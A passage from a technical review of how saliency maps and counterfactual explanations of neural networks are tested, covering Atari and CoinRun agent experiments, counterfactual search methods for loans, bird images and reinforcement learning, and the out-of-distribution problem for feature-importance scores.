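The map passed this test in one respect, since it suggested that the agent was using the score, and changing the score did make the agent play worse. The random and fixed scores are the best evidence because the agent had probably seen those numbers in training, though at other moments. A score that counts down from 3,000 is much stranger and might make almost any agent play badly.

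The test also shows that similar saliency can accompany very different behaviour. This does not prove the map wrong, because an agent can depend on the score just as much when the number is misleading, as a driver who follows road signs still depends on them after someone has turned them the wrong way. The score's brightness on the map therefore need not change, and it can't show whether the agent uses the number as a clock, as a lookup key or in some other way.

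In the game Amidar, enemies close to the player seemed brighter to the researchers on the saliency maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. They recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's distance from the player with its object saliency. The slopes relating the two lay between −0.008 and 0.004 for the five enemies. The researchers then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away, which gave slopes between −0.033 and 0.013, none of them statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded that the pattern people had seen in the maps barely existed.

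The blur-based maps in their appendix complicate this conclusion. On those maps, all five enemies were brighter when closer in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. After the researchers moved the enemies, only one was still brighter when closer (correlation −0.126, p = 0.01). For the other four, the correlation was near zero or had the wrong sign. This is a better argument for interventions than the one in the main text, since observation alone would have supported the hypothesis. But the enemy that still showed the effect also had the most data, so the tests for the other four may have been too small to detect a weak effect.

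Atrey and colleagues again did not measure collision avoidance, the behaviour in the claim. If the agent had memorised a safe route, an enemy's distance would hardly affect its choices, and a flat result would be correct. But if it was dodging enemies, the maps missed an important influence on its choices.

The three studies therefore support treating saliency maps as "exploratory rather than explanatory", because they show that plausible stories based on the maps can fail. They give much less reason to think that the maps were wrong about what the output was sensitive to. Greydanus and colleagues tested that point more directly by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the action that an expert agent was most likely to choose. They trained some agents with useful hints and others with random ones, so they knew which agents' maps should highlight the pixels. The two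 kinds of agent played indistinguishably, but in all three games the maps highlighted the pixels only for the agents trained with useful hints.

### Removing a detector in CoinRun

A 2020 experiment on the game CoinRun went further by turning a hypothesis from attribution into a numerical prediction about behaviour. In CoinRun, the player runs and jumps past enemies and stationary buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. Each level has a newly generated layout, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one route. The agent in this experiment failed about 1 level in 200.

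The researchers applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer of the network instead of to the pixels, with all activations at zero as the baseline. They computed attributions for the network's estimate of the chance of reaching the coin (slightly discounted for time). They then used a standard factorisation method to group activations whose attributions tended to occur together, and interpreted each group by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. One group responded to buzzsaws, another to enemies moving left, and another to coins.

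These labels were still guesses from pictures. To test them, the researchers edited the network so that later layers could no longer receive one group's signal. Each group corresponds to a direction $v$ in the space of the layer's activations, and the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes the component along $v$ while leaving everything at right angles to it unchanged. They built $P$ into the weights of the next layer and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure.

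| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left other failures almost unchanged. If the direction had represented obstacles in general, or if the edit had damaged the network, other failures should have risen too. The result therefore rules out two explanations that remained open in Breakout, that the attribution had found something the agent doesn't use and that the intervention was fat-handed. The second edit was less precise, since failures from right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Enemies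 in CoinRun can change direction, which may explain some of this increase.

In the last row, the buzzsaws still kill the player but are invisible to the original network. Failures rose by 31.83 percentage points, compared with 12.39 points when the researchers removed the buzzsaw direction, so the edit had about 39% of the effect of hiding the buzzsaws completely. The network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws that the attribution display did not identify. Repeating the editing procedure raised this figure to only about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered.

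A buzzsaw stays in view for many frames, and the agent may need to detect it in only a few of them to jump in time. Several weak detectors could therefore prevent most collisions even if each usually failed, so the gap does not mean that the remaining detectors account for 61% of the agent's buzzsaw detection. It does show that an attribution can be correct about one part of a mechanism and still miss other parts that are enough to keep the agent mostly safe. Someone trying to disable a dangerous ability by editing the network would face the same difficulty.

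The sign of an attribution also didn't reliably show whether a feature helped or hurt the agent. Buzzsaws sometimes received positive attribution, as though they improved the agent's chances. The researchers' best guess was that the network can divide credit arbitrarily among features that usually appear together. For example, a coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 points there, the network can add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions give the same estimate in every ordinary level, but they would give different estimates in a level edited to have a coin and no wall.

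Results like these may depend on the variety of the training levels. When the researchers trained agents on only 100 fixed levels, two raters judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable, compared with 84% for agents trained on 100,000 levels. Across the same change, the share of unseen levels that the agents completed rose from about 63% to 99%. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could partly guess which agent they were looking at and stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Still, the results may explain why an interpretable concept was easier to find in CoinRun than in Breakout, where the wall starts the same in every game and an agent can score well without learning a general concept of a tunnel.

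Attribution to hidden parts of a network does not always predict the effect of editing them so well. In two language reward models, *reward-lens* (2026) found weak and mostly negative rank correlations between the size of a component's attribution and the effect of intervening on it, though it used only one pair of responses for each quality tested.

### Later agents and larger tests

Pong is a clearer example of a map that highlights sensible objects while the agent follows the wrong rule. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that agents exploit this correlation. They found it by building agents whose decisions pass through readable relations between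 objects, rather than by looking at saliency maps.

Saliency maps of ordinary Pong agents highlight the ball and both paddles, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. The maps show that the agent's output depends on all three objects, but not whether the agent judges the ball's height from the ball itself or from the opponent's paddle. To separate these two possibilities, Blüml and colleagues altered the game's memory so that the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball remains visible and moves normally, so an agent that tracks it should play as well as before, while an agent that infers the ball's height from the opponent should miss. Performance does fall when the opponent is hidden or behaves differently.

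The same group extended this approach to more than 224 variations of over 33 Atari games. Many make the game easier, such as stopping all the traffic in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road. Earlier tests had mostly made games harder, so a fall in score might have reflected only the added difficulty. In a test of 15 games with one variation each, even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the variations. About 130 human players did better on 13 of the 15 variations than on the original games. The human players always played the variation last, so practice may account for some of their gains, but it can't explain why the agents got worse.

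These results undermine the assumption behind the Breakout test. If agents often fail when a game changes in ways that people find trivial, saliency that does not follow a moved tunnel may accurately reflect a narrow rule. But a lower score alone does not identify that rule. An agent that fails in motionless traffic may have relied on the timing of the cars, or the frames may have been too unfamiliar. The Pong variation is more informative because the researchers had two specific rules in mind before they changed the game.

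Other work has tried to make saliency maps easier to test. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, average that total over a fixed set of frames, and repeat this at different points in training. The objects keep the same size, colour and edges throughout, so a change in their share of the saliency must come from the network's weights. This avoids a common fault of saliency maps, which can highlight an object merely because it is large or has sharp edges. Beylier and colleagues accept that the totals can't establish whether the agent uses an object, and add behavioural tests, such as changing the colours in Breakout.

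Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, instead produce the map with a second network, trained to select a small set of pixels that leads the agent to the same action when everything else is replaced by background. In Super Mario Bros., the agent chose its original action in 95.9% of frames masked according to this map, compared with 16.9% for the blur-based map. The test favours the new method because the second network is trained to do almost exactly what the test measures. In a simulated driving task the gap was much smaller, at 98.1% against 92.7%.

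Zuo and colleagues then used their maps to choose what to edit. Removing a highlighted plant changed Mario's action from moving left to jumping right, and removing a shark in Seaquest stopped the submarine from firing. These are selected examples, but each links a map to a specific prediction about what the agent will do, unlike most claims in the 2020 survey.

All these maps describe the agent's response to a single frame, but success in a task depends on a long series of actions. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) compares inputs' effects on the immediate action with their effects on task success, using robot policies that take in camera images and written instructions. It ranks blocks of input by re-running the policy without them and recording whether the task still succeeds. When the experimenters removed the highest-ranked blocks and ran the task again, this ranking scored 0.810 on a measure of lost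 success, compared with 0.670 for a ranking based on how much the immediate action changed and 0.278 for a random one. An input can therefore have a modest effect on the next movement and still determine whether the robot finishes. When the experimenters kept only the highest-ranked blocks, every method scored poorly, with a best score of 0.104, so the policies needed those inputs but could rarely succeed with them alone.

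Researchers have also intervened on plans inside an agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes edits to the internal state of an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles. On hand-designed levels, the edits made the agent form and carry out a worse plan. A saliency map over the input could not have provided this test, because the plan is in the network's memory, not in the input image. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) tries to describe the whole algorithm such a network has learned.

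None of these experiments has a complete description of the system to compare a map with. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, provide one for the game console, but not for an agent. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 so that gradients can pass through it while it still reproduces the memory and screen of 64 games exactly. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, but the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero everywhere, because the cannon's position is a whole number and an infinitesimal push does not change it. When they used a smooth approximation of this step to calculate the gradient, the gradient was entirely on the cannon. The first map is clearly wrong, since moving the joystick visibly moves the cannon. They have not yet used the system to rank attribution methods or to study a trained agent.

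## Methods that search for a counterfactual automatically

In most of the experiments above, a person decided what to change. Michaud and colleagues also edited their test transitions by hand, but the two works they cite for counterfactual examples describe algorithms that search for the change, one for automated decisions about people and the other for image recognition. Both algorithms produce counterfactual explanations, so the user only has to name a target output.

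### Searching for the smallest change

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues that an explanation can help people affected by an automated decision to understand it, contest it, or get a better one next time, without describing the model's internal workings. In the paper's example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000.

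Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the network's weights. The search for a counterfactual explanation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. For an original input $x$ and a target output $y'$, Wachter and colleagues look for the input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises an output far from the target, the second penalises distance from the original input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The algorithm solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. It also starts from several random points, because a single run can get stuck at a poor solution. The different solutions can serve as alternative explanations.

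For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, the typical gap between one person's value and the median value. Dividing by it makes a change count as small if people commonly differ by that much, and a few extreme values hardly affect it. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, tends to leave most features exactly as they were, which keeps the explanation short.

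This choice can make a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lender's model gives one point for every £1,000 of income and two points for every £1,000 of savings, and approves applications that reach 55 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has £5,000 in savings gets 40 points. The median absolute deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,500 for savings.

| Distance | Income in the closest approved application | Savings in the closest approved application |
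|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences in pounds | £30,000 | £12,500 |
| Absolute differences divided by the MAD | £45,000 | £5,000 |
| Squares of the differences divided by the MAD | £42,000 | £6,500 |

In pounds, £7,500 of extra savings is a smaller change than £15,000 of extra income. After scaling, the savings would have to change by three typical deviations and the income by only one and a half, so the search changes the income. If the scaled changes are squared before they are summed, one large change adds more to the total than two moderate ones, so the search changes both features.

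With the scaled absolute distance, the search returns an income of £40,000 at $\lambda = 0.01$, £44,500 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and £44,950 at $\lambda = 1$. The lender would still refuse an applicant who earned £44,950, so whoever runs the search should set the target slightly above the threshold or check the final answer.

All three rows of the table are true of the same model. An applicant who gets the explanation that mentions only income won't learn from it that savings count too, or that another £7,500 of savings would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn, about discrimination, that a counterfactual explanation that changes someone's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but race may still have mattered if the explanation leaves it unchanged.

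In their own demonstration, they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, using data that tend to produce a bias against black students. They then searched for changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. The search changed the exam score for all five, and it also changed the race of the two black students to white. Someone who read only a white student's explanation would therefore have seen no sign of the network's bias.

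The demonstration also shows that a search can propose impossible inputs. With an unscaled squared distance, the algorithm gave students fractional or negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. When the researchers forced the value to be 0 or 1, the search proposed grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4 for students whose real averages were 3.7 and 2.7. With the scaled absolute distance, the search left the averages unchanged and kept the exam scores sensible.

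Researchers usually judge a counterfactual explanation by four criteria: validity (the changed input gets the target output), proximity (it is close to the original), sparsity (few features change), and plausibility (the changed input could occur in the world). The formula above covers the first three but not plausibility, because it treats the features as independent. A search on medical records could therefore increase a woman's number of pregnancies without increasing her age.

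### Why the same search fails on photographs

An adversarial example is an input that has been changed, often too slightly to see, so that a network gives a different output. Wachter and colleagues point out that finding one is the same optimisation problem as finding a counterfactual explanation. The smallest change that alters the output is usually easy to read in a table with three columns, but it may be invisible in a photograph.

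A search for the smallest change that raises an image's score can choose one that nobody would notice, even when the scorer is linear. Suppose an image has 50,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and each pixel has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Moving every pixel by 0.004 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 2. Each pixel changes by only about one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so the change is invisible. Changing 200 pixels from one extreme to the other can raise the score by the same amount, but visibly. The squared distance is 0.8 for the invisible change and 200 for the visible one, so a search that minimises it will choose the invisible change. The sum of absolute differences, which works well for tables, is 200 for both, so it gives no reason to prefer the change a person could understand.

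Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether a counterfactual could be real matters at least as much as how close it is to the original. They considered their method unready for natural images because they had no good description of which images are possible. Later methods therefore limit the changes the search may make.

### Copying regions from a second image

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) limit the search to material from a real image. In one example, they explain why a network labels a photograph as a Crested Auklet rather than a Red Faced Cormorant. The algorithm takes a second photograph, which the network labels as a Red Faced Cormorant, and looks for the fewest regions that would change the first photograph's label if copied into it.

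The copying happens inside the network. The early layers turn a photograph $I$ into a grid of cells $F(I)$, where each cell is a list of numbers describing one area of the photograph. The later layers turn the grid into a score for each label. With $I'$ for the second photograph, the altered grid is

$$F^* = (1 - a) \circ F(I) + a \circ P\,F(I')$$

Here $a$ is 1 for each cell to replace and 0 for the others, and $\circ$ multiplies cell by cell. The matrix $P$ rearranges the cells of the second grid, so a beak on the right of one photograph can replace a beak on the left of the other. The best explanation is the $a$ that changes the label with the fewest ones.

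Checking every combination would take too long. Goyal and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid for birds, which allows 2,401 ways to replace one cell but about 2.8 million ways to replace two. Their algorithm instead chooses one replacement at a time:

1. Compute the grids for both photographs.
2. Try each cell of the second grid in each position of the first, and run only the later layers on the result.
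3. Keep the single replacement that raises the score of the new label most.
4. Repeat with the remaining cells until the label changes.

This greedy procedure may miss a smaller set of replacements that works only in combination. For larger grids, Goyal and colleagues let $a$ and $P$ take fractional values so they could optimize them with gradients, and added a penalty that pushes the values towards 0 or 1. On the bird photographs, this faster version chose the same replacement as the full search in about 80% of cases.

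Changing the label of a handwritten digit took an average of 2.67 replacements. Changing a bird to a random species took 7.4, and changing it to a similar species took 5.3. The chosen cells lay on the bird 97% of the time, but only 20% of the replacements replaced a body part with the same body part. In one example, the algorithm replaced a bird's head with the long legs of another bird. That replacement may correctly show what raises the network's score, but it is hard to learn anything from it.

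The altered grid may also not correspond to any photograph. The paper's composite pictures, with one region pasted over another, are illustrations, not the inputs that produced the new label. Goyal and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design because they come directly from the network, which is true of how the later layers respond to the grid. Testing how the whole network responds to an auklet with a cormorant's beak would still require editing the photograph and running it through every layer.

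Goyal and colleagues also used the explanations to teach people to recognise birds. In each session, a participant used nine training pictures to learn to tell two species apart, then classified five new pictures without help. After a mistake in training, one group saw the regions that distinguished the two birds. Another group saw a saliency map from Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that contribute most to the network's label, and a third group learned only that the answer was wrong. Average test accuracy was 78.8% with counterfactual explanations, 74.3% with saliency maps and 71.1% without either.

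The participants were 26 graduate students in machine learning, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers report that counterfactual explanations were better than no explanation at a confidence level of 87% and better than the saliency maps at 51%, both below the usual 95%. A smaller study of nine people without a background in machine learning found a larger gain, from 61.7% to 72.4%. Even a reliable gain would show that the explanations help people learn about birds, not that they help people predict the network's mistakes.

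### Drawing the replacement with a generative model

Copying keeps each region realistic, but the combined image may be impossible. A generative model, a network trained to produce new examples similar to its training data, can draw a replacement that fits its surroundings. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) use this to improve occlusion maps in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. They object that blurring a region or filling it with grey or noise gives the classifier an image unlike any in its training data. They instead ask how the output would change if the region contained something else plausible.

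If $r$ is the hidden region, $x_r$ its contents and $x_{\setminus r}$ the rest of the image, the classifier's probability for label $c$ without the region is

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p_G(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big]$$

The generative model $p_G$ samples possible contents for the gap based on the visible part of the image. The classifier then classifies the completed images, and the formula averages its outputs. To choose the region, the algorithm gives each pixel a probability of staying visible, samples many random masks and adjusts the probabilities with gradients. The resulting probabilities form the saliency map. This takes about a minute per image, much longer than computing a gradient map.

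Chang and colleagues compared two methods of finding important regions. The first finds the smallest region whose replacement lowers the score of the original label. The second finds the smallest region that keeps the score high when the algorithm replaces everything else. The first method highlighted more meaningless specks. The classifier had 1,000 possible labels, so a small disturbance could lower one label's score by raising any of the other 999, and adversarial examples exploit this. Raising one particular label's score by accident is harder, so the researchers used the second method for their main results.

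The best generative model also gave more compact maps than the simpler fillings. It got −0.021, compared with 0.766 for blurring, on a score that rewards small crops in which the classifier still recognises the object (lower is better). It did worse than blurring when the researchers used the maps to draw a box around the whole object, with an error rate of 57.0% against 51.6%. They argue that a few pixels may be enough for the classifier, so a good map does not have to cover the whole object. This is reasonable, but it means that neither score directly measures whether the map describes the network accurately.

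In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) redraw a whole Atari frame to show how it would have to differ for an agent to choose another action. An encoder compresses the frame into 16 numbers, and a second network is trained to predict the agent's action probabilities from them. The encoder is trained to make that prediction fail, so it learns to leave out information about the action. A generator then learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Because the 16 numbers don't contain information about the action, the generator has to get it from the probabilities, so changing the probabilities changes the picture.

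The search takes place in a compressed version of the agent's internal state. Starting from the state $z_0$ for the original frame, it looks for the $z$ that minimises

$$\lVert z - z_0 \rVert^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(z, a')\big)$$

where $\pi(z, a')$ is the probability of the new action $a'$. The first term keeps the state close to the original, and the second falls as the new action becomes more likely. The generator receives the action probabilities for the new state, along with the original 16 numbers, and draws the counterfactual frame.

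The search therefore finds an internal state that leads to the new action, but the agent might not choose that action if it saw the picture. The agent receives four frames at once, while the generator draws only one. Olson and colleagues also asked people to judge the pictures rather than measuring how likely the pictures made the new action, because that probability can be high for obviously fake frames and for adversarial examples.

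Thirty people rated frames from Space Invaders from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames scored 4.97 on average, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified version of the method 1.93. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between real and generated frames, but the gap was almost a full point, so this doesn't mean that people found them equally convincing.

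In a more demanding study, Olson and colleagues tested whether counterfactual frames could help people find a fault in an agent. They trained one normal agent and one that could not see its own ship. The two had similar scores, and people could not reliably tell them apart from videos of their play, with 17 of 30 participants picking the faulty agent. That number rose to 27 after participants saw ten counterfactual frames for each agent. None had identified the specific fault before seeing the frames, and 60% did afterwards. The clue was that the ship never moved in the faulty agent's counterfactual frames.

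Another 30 participants saw the most similar real frames in which the agent had chosen another action, taken from 25 million recorded frames. In this group, correct answers fell from 19 to 14, a change that could be due to chance. Real frames are always plausible, but they often change too many things at once. The nearest match was sometimes very different from the original, for example with many enemies added or removed.

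This is good evidence that the generated frames can help people find a fault, though it comes from one game and one fault. The researchers also told participants that one agent was faulty and asked them to choose from four objects it might not see. They adjusted the generator to draw more obvious changes for the faulty agent, which may have made the two sets of pictures easier to tell apart.

The method sometimes draws impossible scenes, such as two submarines in Seaquest, where the player only ever has one. In a Ms. Pac-Man example from *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method was supposed to show when the agent would move left, but Ms. Pac-Man herself was missing from the picture. GANterfactual-RL, a later method by Huber, Demmler and colleagues, drew part of her in the same situation. It uses a network designed to translate images from one category to another.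 *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as one of the few methods available for reinforcement learning agents. The 2025 survey still lists only five methods that explain agents through counterfactual states. One of the five computes a sequence of actions that leads to the counterfactual state, so the agent can reach that state.

### Paired trajectories for learned reward functions

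*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) also uses actions to keep its counterfactuals possible. It explains a learned reward function by showing two short trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, that start in the same state, along with the average reward for each. One is part of what the agent did, and the other is what would have happened if it had acted differently. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight gets 4 and a car that swerves gets 2, so the reader might guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

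The alternative trajectory runs in the real environment, so every scene in it can be reached through a series of actions. The algorithm chooses pairs using a weighted sum of six criteria.

| Criterion | Pairs that score well |
|---|---|
| Validity | The two average rewards differ by a large amount |
| Proximity | The agent's positions and actions, and the objects around it, are similar |
| Diversity | The pair differs from earlier ones in length, starting time, or whether the alternative earns more or less |
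| State importance | The pair starts where the agent strongly prefers some actions to others |
| Realisticness | The alternative earns more than the original |
| Sparsity | Both trajectories are short |

Realisticness measures how plausible the alternative trajectory is. The score is higher when that trajectory earns more reward, because an agent trained on the reward function would be more likely to follow it. The measure also gives low scores to some useful pairs. The pair with the swerving car is easy to understand, but it scores low because the swerving car earns less reward than the original one.

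Wehner and colleagues compared two search algorithms. The more thorough one, Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization, builds a tree of alternative actions from each state in the original trajectory. It repeatedly picks a promising branch, adds an action, plays randomly to the end and updates the branch's estimated score with the result. The simpler one, Deviate and Continue, makes the agent depart from its original path three times and then lets it follow its usual policy. Both methods choose the pair of original and counterfactual trajectories with the best score as the explanation. The tree search took about 15 seconds per pair and got an average score of 1.44. The simpler method took about 5 seconds and got 1.32, while random pairs got 1.1.

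The environment was a gridworld in which an agent rescues people from a burning building, and the reward function was learned from an expert agent's demonstrations. Wehner and colleagues trained a small neural network, as a stand-in for a human reader, on 800 pairs of trajectories. They then tested how well it predicted the average reward of unseen trajectories and the difference in reward within each pair. It did best after training on pairs from the tree search and much worse after training on random pairs. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards never exceeded 0.60, so its predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation.

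A neural network is a poor substitute for a person in some respects. The weight on sparsity had little or even a negative relationship with how much the network learned, but this may not hold for people, who can't compare dozens of features at once as a network can. The researchers also gave the network 46 features they had chosen, such as the time spent using an item or the average distance from an object, instead of the trajectories themselves. They had to guess what the reward might depend on when they chose these features. If it depended on something else, the network could not have found it, however good the pairs were.

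The pairs may also show differences that have no effect on behaviour. The bonus from potential shaping depends on where a trajectory starts and ends. The two trajectories start in the same state but can end in different ones, so a large gap in reward may come partly from harmless shaping. Comparing only trajectories of equal length that start and end in the same states would avoid this problem but exclude many informative comparisons.

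### What a search can and cannot establish

A search can find a change that alters the output without showing which rule connects the two. In the worked example, $g = (x_1 + x_2)/2$ and $q = \min(1,\; x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ both return 1 at $(1,1)$. Suppose a search starts there and looks for the nearest input with an output of 0.5, measuring distance as the sum of absolute differences. For $q$, the answer is $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a distance of 1. For $g$, every point on the line between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is equally close, so the search may return $(0.5, 0.5)$ as well. Someone who saw this result could reasonably guess that the function averages its features. The hand-chosen input $(1,0)$ tests that guess, since $g$ returns 0.5 there and $q$ returns 1.

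Researchers can therefore use the search result to form a hypothesis, as Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps. The participants who studied Space Invaders did this when they noticed that the ship never moved. They also relied on highlights of the differences between the two frames, which look much like a saliency map. When asked which part of the explanation had helped, they most often answered "mostly highlights", for 34% of the frames. A search could probably have led to the gridworld hypothesis too, since removing the single goal block is a small edit that changes the reward from 0 to 1.

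A search can also test the hypothesis that no change of a certain kind affects a network's output. Suppose a developer claims that the skin-lesion network ignores surgical ink. An algorithm could try many ink markings while leaving the skin unchanged. A single realistic marking that changed the diagnosis would refute the claim. If the algorithm found none, the claim would be more credible but not proven, because the search might have stopped too early or tried the wrong markings. Similarly, the explanations for the law school network that changed race contradict any claim that the network ignores race.

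These methods weaken the claim that counterfactual inputs take longer to construct than saliency maps. Goyal and colleagues' method took one to two seconds per bird photograph, and the tree search for reward functions took 15 seconds per pair. A gradient map is still faster, and the generative methods need a lot of training first. The human work usually takes longer than the computation, and a search removes only part of that work. A person no longer has to build the input but still has to work out which changes mattered and what rule they suggest.

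### The conflict between plausibility and faithfulness

An adversarial example is faithful in the narrow sense that the network does give the new output. It fails as an explanation because a person can't see what changed or connect the change to a rule. Generative models make the change visible and realistic, but they can hide what the network relies on.

In the skin-lesion photographs, ink and dangerous-looking lesions usually appear together, and a generative model trained on the photographs would learn this pattern. If the model redraws a harmless mole so that the network predicts cancer, it will probably both change the mole and add ink. The resulting image would be valid and plausible, but it would not show whether the network responded to the mole or to the ink. A doctor might see the darker, more irregular mole and conclude that the network was using sensible evidence.

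Filling in a hidden region has a similar problem. If the algorithm hides the ink, the generative model may redraw it based on the lesion. The output would hardly change, so the map would show the ink as unimportant. If the algorithm keeps only the lesion, the model may draw ink around it, and the lesion would seem to be enough for the diagnosis. The average over plausible images correctly measures how much information the region adds to the rest of the photograph, but not how much the network depends on the region. These two quantities differ most when features are strongly correlated, which is also when a network is most likely to have learned the wrong rule.

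A better generative model does not solve this problem, because it would reproduce the correlations in the training data more accurately. Chang and colleagues expect their method to improve as generative models improve, and better models should draw fewer impossible scenes, such as the second submarine. But to separate ink from lesions, someone has to make an image that is unusual for the training data, such as a cancerous lesion without ink.

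A partial safeguard is to run the network on the finished picture and check that it gives the claimed output. This takes one forward pass and would catch cases where the generator drew something the network doesn't respond to. It would not catch correlated changes, so the next step is to undo the visible differences one at a time. If the redrawn mole has a new shape and new ink, a person can erase the ink and see whether the diagnosis changes back.

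## What a response to an unnatural input can show

To separate the effect of the ink from that of the lesion, a tester needs a kind of photograph that almost never appeared in the training data. A critic can then object that the network's output on such an input shows nothing about how it behaves in normal use. Training corrects the network only on the kinds of input it includes, so the output on other kinds may be an accident.

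A small addition to the averaging function $g$ from the worked example shows how such an accident can happen:

$$f_c(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

If the training data contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the second term is 0 for every example. The derivative of the training error with respect to $c$ is then also 0, so plain gradient training leaves $c$ at its random starting value. If that value is 3, the network averages the features on familiar inputs, as $g$ does, but at $(1,0)$ it returns 3.5, where $g$ returns 0.5. A tester who tried $(1,0)$ would reject the averaging rule, although the rule correctly describes the network on every input it normally receives.

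The objection also applies to saliency maps. At $(1,1)$ the gradient of $f_c$ is 3.5 for the first feature and −2.5 for the second, and occlusion and integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ give the same two numbers. For $g$, all three methods give 0.5 for both features. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, object, like Chang and colleagues, that blurred pictures are unlike the training data. The dimmed copies that integrated gradients uses are unlike it too. The raw gradient depends only on inputs very close to the real one, but it measures the effect of changing one pixel alone, and in real photographs neighbouring pixels usually change together.

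### Removed words and the random seed

The usual objection is that when someone removes part of an input and the score drops, the cause could be either the missing information or the strangeness of what is left. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the cause is not ambiguous for one trained network, since replacing the features did cause the drop.

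Hase and colleagues argue that the problem lies in what people take an explanation to mean. Someone who hears that a word was important expects its importance score to reflect how the network learned to treat the word as evidence. But if the altered text is unlike anything in training, the score also depends on the random seed and the designer's settings, just as the output of $f_c$ at $(1,0)$ depends on the starting value of $c$. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a borrowed term for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

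One example is a version of the language model BERT trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. A common method explains a judgement by replacing the word with a mask symbol and recording how the score changes. Since the input is only one word, every explanation compares that word's score with the same number, the network's output for a lone mask. The sentiment data contained no masks, so they did not determine that number.

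To make altered inputs familiar to the networks, Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text, with the same label, that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, chosen at random. This training lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On texts with words removed, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points over standard networks.

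The training also changed how good explanations appeared to be. One common score measures how much confidence a network loses when it receives only the words an explanation selects, so lower is better. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a random search through small sets of words found sets that made standard networks slightly more confident than the full text did (a loss of −1.54 points). The retrained networks lost 15.38 points on the best sets the search found. For words selected by integrated gradients, the loss instead fell from 43.76 points to 32.91. Hase and colleagues suggest that the scores are easier to optimise on unfamiliar inputs because it is easier to find words that push the confidence to one extreme.

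They also compared five ways of removing words from standard networks. Using the mask symbol and hiding words from the network's attention preserved the most accuracy. Averaging over plausible replacement words often gave accuracy more than 10 points below the best method. They treat accuracy as a sign of how familiar an input is to the network, which is doubtful for replacement words because a new word that fits the sentence can add evidence for the wrong label.

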